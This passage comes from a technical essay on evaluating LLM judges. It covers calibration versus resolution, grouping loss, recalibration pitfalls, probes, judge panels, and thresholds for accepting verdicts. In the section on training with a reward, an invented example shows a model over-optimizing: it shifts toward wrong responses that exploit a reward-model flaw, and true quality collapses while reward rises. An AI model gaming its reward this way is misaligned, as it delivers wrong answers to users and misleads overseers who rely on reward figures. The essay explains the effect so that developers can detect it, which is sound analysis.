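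The Brier score doesn't show how large the grouping loss is. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible classifier on an unpredictable task or from a poor classifier on a predictable one. Scores and outcomes alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so estimating grouping loss requires information about the inputs.

The irreducible loss depends on what input the judge has. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split this loss into uncertainty that additional information would remove and randomness that would remain. If some otherwise sound answers are wrong because they rely on an outdated figure, a judge that has only the text may be unable to tell which ones, but a judge with a search engine might be able to.

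### What recalibration does change

Suppose that before recalibration, the fluency judge gave 0.95 to fluent answers and 0.55 to the others. Its calibration error was 0.077 and its Brier score was 0.320, well above the 0.25 it would get by always stating the base rate. Recalibration lowers the Brier score to 0.244 but leaves the AUC at 0.58.

Recalibrated scores can also lead to much better decisions. Suppose accepting a correct answer gains one point and accepting an incorrect one loses two. Accepting an answer is then worthwhile if its chance of being correct is above two thirds.

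| Scores in use | Answers accepted | Correct among them | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency judge, original scores | 500 | 290 | −130 |
| Fluency judge after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that sees the reasoning | 500 | 450 | 350 |

Recalibration prevents a loss of 130 points by showing that no answer is a safe bet. It can't gain the 350 points, because neither fluency group contains enough correct answers.

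If a mistake lost the company only one point, the threshold would be one half. Using the original scores, the company would accept all 1,000 answers and break even. After recalibration, it would accept only the fluent ones and gain 80 points, compared with 400 using the judge that has access to the reasoning.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that if a recalibration function never decreases, any decisions made with a threshold on the new scores could also have been made with a threshold on the original scores. Recalibration helps people find the right threshold because they can compare the new scores directly with how bad each kind of mistake would be.

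The improvement is much larger when a judge has good evidence but reports it badly. Suppose the judge that sees the reasoning uses its scale backwards, giving 0.1 to most sound answers and 0.9 to most unsound ones. Its Brier score is 0.73 and its AUC is 0.10. Replacing each score with the observed frequency of sound answers at that score lowers the Brier score to 0.09 and raises the AUC to 0.90. Alves and Vermeersch's probe had a milder version of this problem, and its high resolution became visible in its Brier score only after Platt scaling.

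Platt scaling can reverse a judge's scores because its curve may slope downwards, but not every recalibration method can. Temperature scaling can at best push all the scores towards 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Standard isotonic regression also ends up at 0.25. Its fit is flat, as it was for the judge that is always wrong, so it gives every answer 0.50 and loses the judge's excellent evidence.

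### How recalibration can do harm

Isotonic regression does this harm by merging scores that correspond to different rates of correctness, and histogram binning can do the same. The earlier judge gave 0.82 to responses that were correct 60 percent of the time, and 0.88 to an equal number that were correct 90 percent of the time. Ten equal-width bins put both groups in the same bin, so every response in them gets a recalibrated score of 0.75, the average of the two rates.

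| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.12 | 0.0225 | 0.189 |
| After histogram binning | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| After recalibrating the two scores separately | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |

ECE and the Brier score both improve after binning, so an auditor who checks only these would approve the change, even though the judge can no longer help anyone choose between responses. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning always adds grouping loss equal to the variance of the frequencies within the bins, so a bin is harmless only if every score in it has the same frequency.

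Isotonic regression can also merge scores by chance. Suppose the true frequencies of correct responses at two neighbouring scores are 0.70 and 0.80, and the fit uses 20 labels for each score. In roughly three samples out of ten, the lower score will have at least as many correct responses as the higher one, and the method will give both the same value. A system that selects responses can avoid these ties by ranking responses by their original scores and using the recalibrated scores only as probabilities.

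The theorem assumes that the recalibrator has the true frequencies, but in practice it must estimate them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested recalibration on German credit data. They fitted a curve that never decreases to one set of cases and tested it on another. The log-loss of a logistic regression improved from 0.73 to 0.55. But for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, it worsened from 0.52 to 0.63, and for the average of the two models it worsened from 0.52 to 0.75. The Brier scores hardly changed. The log-losses probably worsened because the fitted curves were too close to 0 or 1 in places, which hurts log-loss far more than the Brier score. These figures come from a single split of the data, but they show that recalibration can make a score worse on new cases.

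Charpentier and Fernandes Machado measured grouping loss directly in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration error of three models and left their grouping loss almost unchanged. A model that used two input variables instead of one had much lower grouping loss, and rounding the scores increased it.

### When the recalibrator also sees length or topic

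Many practical recalibration methods use more than the score. A developer might fit one curve for mathematics questions and another for history, or include the length of the answer. Such a method can increase resolution without contradicting the theorem, because its output is not a function of the score alone. Its resolution can be at most that of the frequency of correct responses given both the score and the added information.

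Suppose half the answers in each fluency group are long, and sound reasoning is 10 percentage points more common than the group's average in long answers and 10 points less common in short ones. Among fluent answers, the long ones are then correct 66 percent of the time and the short ones 50 percent. Among the others, the rates are 50 and 34 percent. Resolution doubles, from 0.0064 to 0.0128, but grouping loss falls only from 0.1536 to 0.1472. Length adds some of the missing evidence, but nearly all the rest is in the reasoning, which neither fluency nor length measures directly.

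The uses of the extra information depend on where it varies. All responses to a prompt have the same topic, so a separate increasing curve for each topic never changes their order and can't improve best-of-N selection. Length differs between responses to the same prompt, so using it can change which one is selected. This may improve selection, or it may add a bias if the annotators who supplied the labels preferred long answers.

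Another judge's score is also additional information, even if that judge is worse. Tasche gives an example in which one feature allows better decisions than another, however the different errors are weighted, but using both is still better than using the stronger one alone.

Combining calibrated scores can produce a score that needs recalibration. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, each of two calibrated scores is either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both scores are 0.25, always happens when both are 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Averaging the scores doubles the resolution, from 0.0625 to 0.125, but the average is miscalibrated. For example, the event never happens when the average is 0.25. Recalibrating the averages of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0, 0.5 and 1 fixes this and keeps the added resolution.

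### When the judge reads the input again

A judge that gives a poor score may do better with more time, a better prompt or a second attempt. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the judge computes the new score from the question and the response, not from the old score. The inequality limits the new score to the information in the question and the response, which can be far more than the old score contained.

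When Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare responses it had scored equally, the model usually picked the one that the reference preferred. No function of two equal scores could have done better than guessing.

Whether a second step is only recalibration depends on what it receives. Giving a model only its earlier score and asking for a more careful estimate is recalibration, however long the model reasons. If the model also gets the response, it can look for evidence that it missed the first time. A judge's written explanation is an intermediate case, because it may mention a specific error that the final score does not reveal. Token probabilities are another intermediate case, if the auditor saved them.

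Running the judge again doesn't help if it ignores the same information every time. If the fluency judge gives slightly different scores on each run, averaging a thousand runs removes this variation. But each score still depends only on fluency and random noise, so the average can't have a resolution above 0.0064. To exceed that limit, the judge has to use some other part of the input.

### Evidence that a simple reader cannot use

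The most fundamental objection is that evidence can be present without being usable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that by Shannon's definition, an encrypted message contains as much information about a plan as the original text, because a computer with unlimited power could decrypt it. But a person who can't break the code learns nothing from the message. Decrypting it therefore increases the information they can use, even though, by the data processing inequality, no processing can add Shannon information.

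To make this exact, Xu and colleagues specify which prediction rules a reader is able to use. The usable information in a signal is the amount by which it lowers the reader's best achievable log-loss:

usable information = lowest log-loss without the signal − lowest log-loss with it

If the reader can use any rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If the reader is limited to linear predictions under squared error, the corresponding quantity is the linear version of resolution that Dimitriadis and Puke estimate.

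Under this definition, computation can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because a computed feature makes existing information easier to use but does not add any new information.

Suppose a judge's internal activations include two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the response is correct exactly when they are equal. A linear probe, which can only add weighted inputs, gets zero usable bits from them. It does no better than predicting 0.5 every time, because neither number on its own is related to correctness. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the same kind of probe can read the answer from the product and gets the full bit. But if the judge's score depends only on the first number, no recalibrator can recover the answer from it.

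Recalibration can make a score more usable. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 from the earlier judge both indicate a correct response, and a table of observed frequencies lets even someone who assumed that higher is better use all the evidence in the judge's scores.

With enough labels, a table of the fraction correct at each score value captures nearly all the information about correctness in a score with few distinct values. A model's activations may consist of thousands of numbers, which have far too many combinations to tabulate. If a linear probe finds no information about correctness in them, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

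## Finding where the evidence was lost and recovering it

Adjusting a score cannot restore evidence that the score lacks, but an earlier step may still contain it. A judge reads a question and a response, computes activations, turns them into probabilities for the next token, and writes a score. Evidence about correctness can disappear at any of these steps, or it may never have been in the text. An auditor can locate the loss by measuring resolution before and after each step on the same labelled cases.

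### Measuring resolution at each stage

Suppose a judge grades 2,000 responses, half of them correct, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. The figures below are invented.

| Evidence available | How the auditor turns it into a forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The written score | Look up the observed frequency at each score | 0.020 |
| The judge's probability for every possible score | Average the scores and recalibrate | 0.035 |
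| The judge's activations | Train a probe | 0.060 |
| The question and the response | Ask a stronger judge or an expert | 0.100 |
| The question, the response and outside sources | Let an expert look things up | 0.180 |

Reading all the judge's probabilities would add 0.015 with almost no extra work. The probe adds another 0.025, so the activations contain evidence that is missing from the judge's output. The auditor could use the probe's score instead, or train the judge so that its output reflects more of this evidence. A further 0.040 is in the text, but the probe can't extract it from the activations. A better prompt, a direct comparison of responses or a stronger judge might recover it. The last 0.080 is not in the text at all, so the judge would need a reference answer or a search tool.

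The auditor should fit and recalibrate each forecast on one set of prompts and compare the Brier scores on another.

Every row after the first is a lower bound, because a better reader might recover more evidence. A weak probe can therefore make the loss appear at the wrong step. If a better probe reached 0.090 in this example, the judge would have lost only 0.010 before the activations and 0.070 after them. The remedy would then be to read the judge differently rather than replace it.

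### Reading every probability instead of the top score

The last step is the easiest to check. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 9. For one response it gives 55 percent probability to a 7 and 45 percent to an 8, and for another it gives 55 percent to a 7 and 45 percent to a 6. It writes 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.45 and 6.55.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score, for four judges on two preference benchmarks. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored RewardBench responses one at a time without reasoning first, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 percent.

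Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's top scores tied on 17 percent of the pairs, and the average was higher for the better response in 72 percent of those. A tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties this way adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points. For Llama, 35 percent of the pairs tied and the average was right on 69 percent of them, which adds 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

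Resolution therefore rose. Using the average only to break GPT-4o's ties would raise outcome resolution by 0.17 × 0.22² = 0.008, which no recalibration of the top scores could do.

With 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20 percent of pairs. But when Wang and colleagues rounded the averages to whole numbers, the finer scale cut ties from 16 to 3 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from keeping only the most probable score, not from having too few possible scores.

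This remedy needs access to token probabilities. If a commercial interface doesn't provide them, an auditor can approximate the result by running the judge several times and averaging its scores, though this costs more.

### Looking for different cases behind the same score

To find evidence lost before the output, an auditor can look for responses that share a score but differ in how often they are correct. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed an estimator of grouping loss that does this in five steps:

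1. Sort the responses into about 15 bins by score.
2. Within each bin, use half of the labels to fit a decision tree, which divides the responses into regions by their features so as to separate correct responses from incorrect ones.
3. Use the other half to compute the frequency of correct responses in each region.
4. Measure how much these frequencies vary around the frequency for the whole bin.
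5. Subtract the variation that chance and the binning would produce.

Suppose a bin has n responses in the second half of the data, of which a fraction c are correct. Region j has n_j of them, with a fraction m_j correct. The raw estimate for the bin is

Σ (n_j/n)(m_j − c)²

This is Murphy's resolution term computed inside one bin, with regions in place of scores, so Ferro and Fricker's correction for chance also applies.

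For example, 200 responses might score between 0.6 and 0.8, with 140 of them correct. The tree separates 100 responses that show their working, 85 of them correct, from 100 that do not, 55 of them correct. Both frequencies differ from the bin's 0.70 by 0.15, so the raw estimate is 0.15², or 0.0225. Subtracting the correction for chance, 0.0008, leaves 0.0217. With ten regions of 20 responses each, chance alone would add about 0.0095, so the correction would matter far more.

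The bin also mixes responses that the score already distinguishes, such as those scored 0.62 and 0.78. To remove the variance this adds, the auditor fits a smooth curve of frequency against score and subtracts the curve's variance within the bin. If the scores are spread evenly and the curve rises in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.8, that variance is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033. Subtracting it leaves a final estimate of 0.0184 for the bin. The estimate for the judge is the average over all bins, weighted by their size.

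This is an estimate of a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the estimator counts only differences between regions, and responses within a region may also differ. For example, some responses that show their working may be almost certainly correct and others doubtful. For the earlier judge that read only fluency, splitting the answers by length would reveal only 0.0064 of the grouping loss of 0.1536. In a small sample, noise can also push the estimate above the true loss.

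The choice of features determines which step the auditor is testing. If the tree splits on the judge's activations, a positive estimate means that the activations contain evidence missing from the score. If it splits on properties of the text, such as whether a response shows its working, a positive estimate means that the missing evidence was in the text, although the judge's activations may not contain it.

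Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, not on AI judges. Most of the 15 image classifiers had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, and recalibration left it unchanged. They had little or none on the standard test photographs. A text classifier likewise had grouping loss only on topics missing from its training. If judges behave similarly, an audit on a benchmark that resembles their training data could miss most of their grouping loss.

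### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can miss evidence that the activations contain. It may miss combinations of activations, as in the earlier example, or read the wrong layer or token. It may also be trained on too few labels. With 4,000 activations and 500 labelled responses, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random, so it may learn noise and predict new cases badly.

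An auditor can check a probe's sensitivity by planting obvious errors in some responses and training the same kind of probe to detect them. If that probe also fails, the original probe's failure to detect correctness is only weak evidence about the judge.

A successful probe also needs checking, since it may have learned only that some topics are easier than others. Testing it on responses to the same prompt rules this out. The auditor can also train a classifier on the text alone, without the judge's activations. If the classifier does equally well, the evidence is easy to find in the text, and the probe's success doesn't show that the judge has computed anything more.

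### Correcting a judge group by group

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a judge's activations to correct its stated confidence. The judge, Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B, compares two responses and outputs its confidence that people would prefer the first. The method, CallM, subtracts the model's activations for one response from those for the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. An algorithm uses these numbers and the stated confidence to search for groups of response pairs where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, and corrects it.

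The aim is multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups at once. For example, a judge that favours long answers is overconfident in the first response when it is much longer than the second. The researchers do not have to list such groups in advance.

CallM was tested on five datasets of human preferences or verified answers, with all pairs that shared a prompt kept in the same split. Platt scaling, which uses only the stated confidence, is a useful comparison.

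| Dataset | Accuracy: original | Platt | CallM | Log-loss: original | Platt | CallM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 63% | 64% | 69% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Arena conversations | 63% | 65% | 68% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE (multilingual prompts) | 64% | 65% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 86% | 88% | 93% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 79% | 80% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

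On average, CallM lowered log-loss by 0.136. Platt scaling alone lowered it by 0.090, so about two thirds of the improvement required no new evidence. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, and Platt scaling accounts for 1.4 of them, probably by offsetting the judge's preference for one position. The paper doesn't report resolution, but the other 3.2 points make it very likely that resolution also rose.

Most of the extra evidence could be recovered without the judge's activations. When the researchers replaced the activations with embeddings from a small, separate text model, average accuracy was 74.6 percent, compared with 75.6 for the full method and 72.4 for Platt scaling. This version can be used with judges behind a commercial interface, which doesn't expose activations.

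Some of that evidence may reflect the dataset more than response quality. A tree-based model given the same inputs could tell with about 98 percent accuracy whether either response came from the judge's own model family. CallM may therefore have learned which models' answers tend to win. If so, the gain would shrink on responses from new models, but the researchers did not hold out whole models to test this. CallM would also learn the annotators' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

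Accuracy changes only through the verdicts that the correction reverses:

change in accuracy = share of verdicts reversed × (2 × accuracy of the new verdicts − 1)

If CallM reverses 10 percent of the verdicts and the new verdicts are right 65 percent of the time, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If they are right only 45 percent of the time, accuracy falls by 1 point. The researchers prove that accuracy must rise if the corrected scores are well enough calibrated among the reversed verdicts, because each new verdict has a corrected probability of at least one half. Calibration over the whole dataset would not guarantee this.

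The researchers also prove that a group's bias can survive if the inputs miss both part of the judge's error and part of the information about which pairs belong to the group. Telling the algorithm which pairs belong removes this problem. On the PKU data, the error measure for groups defined by length was 22.5 for the original judge, 18.6 after Platt scaling and 5.6 with CallM. It fell to 2.8 when the researchers supplied the known bias groups, including which response was longer. An auditor who knows of a bias should therefore include it explicitly.

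### Training the judge to report a probability

Another remedy is to train the judge itself to state better probabilities. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability that the second response is better and y is 1 if the annotator preferred it and 0 otherwise. Because this is a proper scoring rule, the judge maximizes its expected reward by stating the true share of annotators who prefer the second response, even though each training pair has only one label.

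The table compares the trained judges with the same models before training. The labels are majority votes among ten simulated annotators.

| Judge | Source of the probability | Agreement | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Token probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| | After temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| | Trained judge | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Token probabilities | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
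| | After temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| | Trained judge | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

For Gemma, training gave a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling but a much better Brier score. The paper doesn't report resolution, but the bounds used earlier for JudgeBench also apply here, and they suggest that outcome resolution probably rose. If it hadn't, some temperature-scaled scores would have been off by at least 0.43, which is unlikely with an ECE of 0.083.

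It is much less certain whether the judge's confidence became more useful for identifying its errors. If calibration error is as low as the ECE allows, outcome resolution rose from 0.134 to 0.163, but resolution on the correctness event fell from 0.040 to 0.026. The trained judge makes fewer mistakes, but its confidence may be less useful for finding those that remain. The same calculation for Qwen gives a similar result.

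Li and colleagues also conclude that, for a fixed budget, one label on each of 50,000 prompts is better than ten labels on each of 5,000. But they used reinforcement learning for the larger set and supervised training for the smaller one, so the advantage could come from the data or the method.

The evidence from people is more limited. On the test set labelled by people, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. This supports the Gemma judge's verdicts, but the test did not compare its probabilities with how people's votes were divided.

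### Adding more judges

A second judge may detect what the first one missed. Each added judge can separate responses that received the same votes from the existing panel. If the auditor knows how often responses are correct for every combination of votes, adding a judge cannot lower resolution. It raises resolution whenever the new votes provide information about correctness that the existing votes do not.

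*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves this monotonicity result for the Brier score and log-loss. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help, because the auditor can reverse its votes. If judges err independently, one that is right 30 percent of the time is as useful as one that is right 70 percent of the time.

In practice, nobody can estimate the frequency for every combination of votes. Thirty-eight judges with two possible votes each have about 275 billion combinations, so researchers usually add up weighted votes and recalibrate the total. The monotonicity result does not hold for this total. Suppose a panel has one judge that is right 80 percent of the time and three identical copies of a judge that is right 65 percent of the time. If each vote is weighted by the log-odds of the judge's accuracy, the good judge gets 1.39 and the three copies together get 1.86. The copies outvote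 the good judge whenever they disagree with it, so the panel's accuracy is only 65 percent. If the two kinds of judge err independently, the good judge is right in 68 percent of those disagreements, but a recalibration curve that can only rise cannot reverse the panel's decisions.

On four benchmarks, Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the five most accurate judges, after recalibrating both. The full panel had lower log-loss on all four, including JudgeBench (0.016 against 0.019) and RewardBench 2 (0.006 against 0.013).

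These results are too good to be credible evidence about the panels. On JudgeBench, the weighted vote of all 38 judges was right on 74 percent of pairs. After recalibration with a three-parameter curve whose only input was the combined score, accuracy on held-out pairs was almost 100 percent. Recalibration also raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70 to 100 percent. The most likely explanation is that the data always coded the correct response as the same option, so the curve could give that option a probability near 1 whatever the votes were. More flexible curves reached a log-loss of 0.001, the lowest possible when probabilities are capped at 0.999. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting should make results on held-out pairs worse.

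If the label never varied, the uncertainty term was zero and no panel could have any resolution. The small differences in log-loss would then reflect only how close each curve came to 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether keeping weak judges raises resolution.

The accuracies before recalibration are more informative, because the weighting treats both options alike. They are higher for the smaller panel, at 79 percent against 74 on JudgeBench and 96 against 94 on RewardBench. This doesn't contradict the monotonicity result, but it suggests that the weighted total lost some of the evidence in the full panel, as in the example with three copies.

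Li also describes cases where a full panel did no better than a smaller one, or slightly worse. On the benchmark LLMBar, the ten most accurate judges did about as well as all 53. The full panel included two judges that were right less than half the time and one whose verdicts were readable for only 54 percent of pairs. On RewardBench 2, four judges with some missing verdicts slightly worsened a panel of 174 closely related reward models. The doubts about the labels apply here too, but unreadable verdicts and near-duplicate judges are plausible reasons for a panel to fail.

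An auditor can run a sounder test by entering every pair in both orders, fitting the weights jointly so that near-copies share their influence, and measuring resolution on new prompts with and without the weak judges.

### Giving the judge more to work with

If the probabilities, the activations and other judges all fall short of what an expert could achieve, the judge needs either more computation or more information.

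Asking a judge to reason before its verdict lets it use more computation. When Li and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen judge to reason before stating its confidence, agreement rose from 67 to 72 percent and the Brier score improved from 0.228 to 0.197. ECE fell only from 0.185 to 0.169, so better calibration probably explains little of the improvement, and outcome resolution probably rose.

But reasoning can also remove evidence from the output probabilities. Once a judge has written an argument for a 7, it gives almost all its probability to a 7, even if another attempt would have led to a 5. In Wang and colleagues' study, reasoning cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the average score by 6.5 points across the four judges, though by only 0.6 for GPT-4o. But in direct comparisons,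 some small judges did far worse without reasoning.

An auditor can try to get both benefits by letting the judge reason several times and averaging the results. The judges in both comparisons date from 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller for current models.

A reference answer or a search tool gives the judge new information. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to 200 responses because it can't check a figure they quote, and 60 percent of them are correct. When given the source, the judge scores half of them 0.95 and the other half 0.25. If both scores are calibrated, resolution among these responses rises from zero to 0.35² = 0.1225. An auditor can measure the real effect by running the same judge on the same cases with and without the source.

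The labels should not come from the same reference answer the judge is given, because then a judge that copies the reference will look perfect even when the reference is wrong.

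## What each use of the score requires

Some uses of a score don't require recovering lost evidence, which takes labels, access to the model or extra computation. Thresholds, best-of-N selection, training and estimates of average quality each depend on calibration and resolution in a different way.

### Accepting some verdicts and reviewing the rest

Suppose a human review costs a company $1 and accepting a wrong answer costs $10. The company should accept an answer without review if its chance of being wrong is below 10 percent. If the score is calibrated, the company can set the threshold at 0.9. The share of answers it accepts still depends on how well the score separates safe answers from doubtful ones, as Alves and Vermeersch showed with the wide gap between their probe and their AI judge.

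A limit on the average error rate among accepted answers is looser than a limit on each answer's chance of error. If half the answers are right 98 percent of the time and the other half 84 percent, accepting them all gives a 9 percent error rate, which meets a 10 percent limit. But accepting an answer from the second half has an expected cost of $1.60, which is more than the price of a review.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a way to choose the threshold for a given error limit. The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities for the same response. The closer the average is to one half, the more uncertain the verdict. The method then uses the loosest threshold that keeps errors low enough on labelled pairs. For a 10 percent limit, the number of errors plus one can be at most 10 percent of the number of accepted verdicts,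 so 100 accepted verdicts may include nine errors.

The table shows coverage at that limit. AUC is for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy | AUC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeBench | 58% | 0.58 | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 74% | 0.69 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 77% | 0.78 | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 81% | 0.74 | 59.4% |
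| Skywork-Critic-8B | RewardBench | 90% | 0.80 | 99.6% |

Coverage depends on the judge's accuracy as well as on its uncertainty signal. Skywork-Critic was wrong on 9.6 percent of the RewardBench pairs, so accepting every verdict would have met the error limit.

For Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, stated confidence and the two-order probability had almost the same ECE (0.059 and 0.062) but very different AUCs (0.485 and 0.761). About 13 percent of the single-order verdicts were wrong, and filtering by stated confidence can't reduce that to 10 percent because its AUC is near one half. With the two-order probability, the company could accept 93.5 percent of the verdicts at that error rate.

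Badshah and colleagues also state a theorem that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays within the limit for any judge, as long as the labelled and new pairs come from the same distribution. The theorem is wrong as stated. If a judge errs on 25 percent of pairs and its uncertainty signal is random, 25 percent of the accepted verdicts will be wrong at any threshold. No threshold can then meet a lower limit, so the method should accept nothing. But in about 7 percent of large labelled samples, enough of the verdicts with the lowest uncertainty will be right by chance that the method sets a threshold anyway. The proof wrongly treats the labelled pairs and a new pair as interchangeable after the threshold has been fitted to the labelled ones.

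In their experiments, the average error stayed within the limit, at 9.7 to 9.9 percent on the three main benchmarks. But an average over many trials can hide the problem. If trials with no accepted verdicts count as zero error, the random signal above would show an average error below 2 percent. A company can protect itself by checking the chosen threshold on a second labelled sample. If 29 accepted verdicts in that sample are all correct, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than 10 percent.

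Such checks don't help if the cases then change. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on RewardBench and applied it to the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, between 15 and 20 percent of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks were too strict for RewardBench, where 3.5 to 6.7 percent of accepted verdicts were wrong. Noisy labels also make the method too strict, because some correct verdicts are counted as wrong. Flipping 5 percent of the labels cut coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench from 25 to 6 percent.

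### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so applying the same strictly increasing recalibration to all the candidates can't improve it. High pooled resolution doesn't guarantee good choices either, as GPT-5's results in Landesberg's main study showed.

Calibration matters when someone also reads the winner's score as a probability, for example to decide whether to show the response. A score calibrated over all responses may be far too high for the winners.

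Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90 percent of responses correct, and half are hard, with 10 percent correct. On both kinds of prompt, a judge gives a high score to 90 percent of correct responses and 10 percent of incorrect ones. Overall, 90 percent of high-scored responses are correct, so the calibrated value of a high score is 0.90. Most high-scored responses come from easy prompts, where 99 percent of them are correct. On hard prompts, only 50 percent of high-scored responses are correct.

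Now the system generates 16 responses to each prompt and picks a high-scoring one if it can. Nearly every hard prompt has at least one high-scoring response, so hard prompts supply almost half the high-scoring winners, and only 75 percent of those winners are correct. An auditor who wants to know what the winner's score means should therefore label winners, not a random sample of candidates.

Deciding how many responses to generate also requires calibrated probabilities, as the process reward models that stopped after about one attempt showed.

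### Training a model on the reward

Training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. In the standard method, the language model is rewarded for high-scoring responses and penalised for moving away from its original behaviour. Balashankar and colleagues give the form of the best solution:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 2.3 and 1.1, then with β = 1 the trained model prefers the first with odds of e^1.2, or 77 to 23. Doubling both rewards or halving β changes the odds to 92 to 8.

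Rescaling can therefore change the result of training without adding any evidence. For example, Balashankar and colleagues trained on within-prompt ranks instead of rewards. This matched the leading methods on ordinary win rates and beat them on two tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness. Adapting the ranks to how people would later use the model, such as with best-of-N selection, improved win rates in that use by 3 to 8 percent.

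The formula also shows how resolution enters. A small increase in 1/β raises the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward is above the prompt's average. The average quality of the responses to that prompt therefore changes at the rate

covariance of quality and reward among the model's current responses

Replacing quality with the reward itself in the covariance gives the variance of the reward. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal rewards therefore produces slow progress unless developers stretch the scale or weaken the penalty. If the reward is a probability of correctness that is calibrated within the prompt, the covariance and the variance both equal the within-prompt resolution, and the share of correct responses rises at that rate.

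The covariance is taken over the model's current responses, which change during training. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which a prompt has three kinds of response: poor ones with a reward of 0, good ones with a reward of 2, and rare ones that are wrong but get a reward of 4 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

| | Original model | β = 1 | β = 1/2 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
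| Good responses | 49.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% | 14.3% |
| Exploits | 0.1% | 1.3% | 9.7% | 85.7% |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.16 | 3.71 |

The reward keeps rising, but quality improves only at first and then collapses, which is called over-optimization. An auditor would not have predicted this from the original model's responses, where the reward's AUC is 0.998 and a labelled sample of 500 would probably contain no exploits. At β = 1/4, the AUC falls close to zero because nearly all the wrong responses score above the good ones.

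Recalibrating before training is unlikely to prevent this, because the labelled data contain almost no responses with a reward of 4. Developers can detect it by periodically labelling samples from the model being trained. If the average reward rises while the share of correct responses stays flat or falls, the earlier audit no longer applies to the responses the reward model is scoring.

### Estimating a model's average quality

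Sometimes people only want to know what share of a model's responses are correct. If a judge's scores are calibrated on those responses, their average equals that share, even if the judge has zero resolution. But if a judge gives every response 0.8, its average will still be 0.8 on the next model, however good or bad that model is.

For a judge that accepts or rejects each response, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and Sp (specificity) the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. If a share b of the responses are correct, the judge accepts a share

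v = Se × b + (1 − Sp)(1 − b)

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = (v + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

If Se is 0.9, Sp is 0.7 and the judge accepts 60 percent of responses, the corrected share is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent. Without the correction, the acceptance rate would overstate the model's accuracy by 10 points.

Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also multiplies the sampling variance of v by 1/(Se + Sp − 1)², which is 25 when both rates are 0.6 and about 1.6 when both are 0.9. If half the responses are correct and the two rates are equal, resolution is (Se − 0.5)², so the multiplier is 1/(4 RES). In that case, with both rates at 0.6, 10,000 verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 400 human labels would, even if the auditor knows the rates exactly.

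In practice the auditor has to estimate the rates from human labels, which adds to the error. The full variance in Lee and colleagues is approximately

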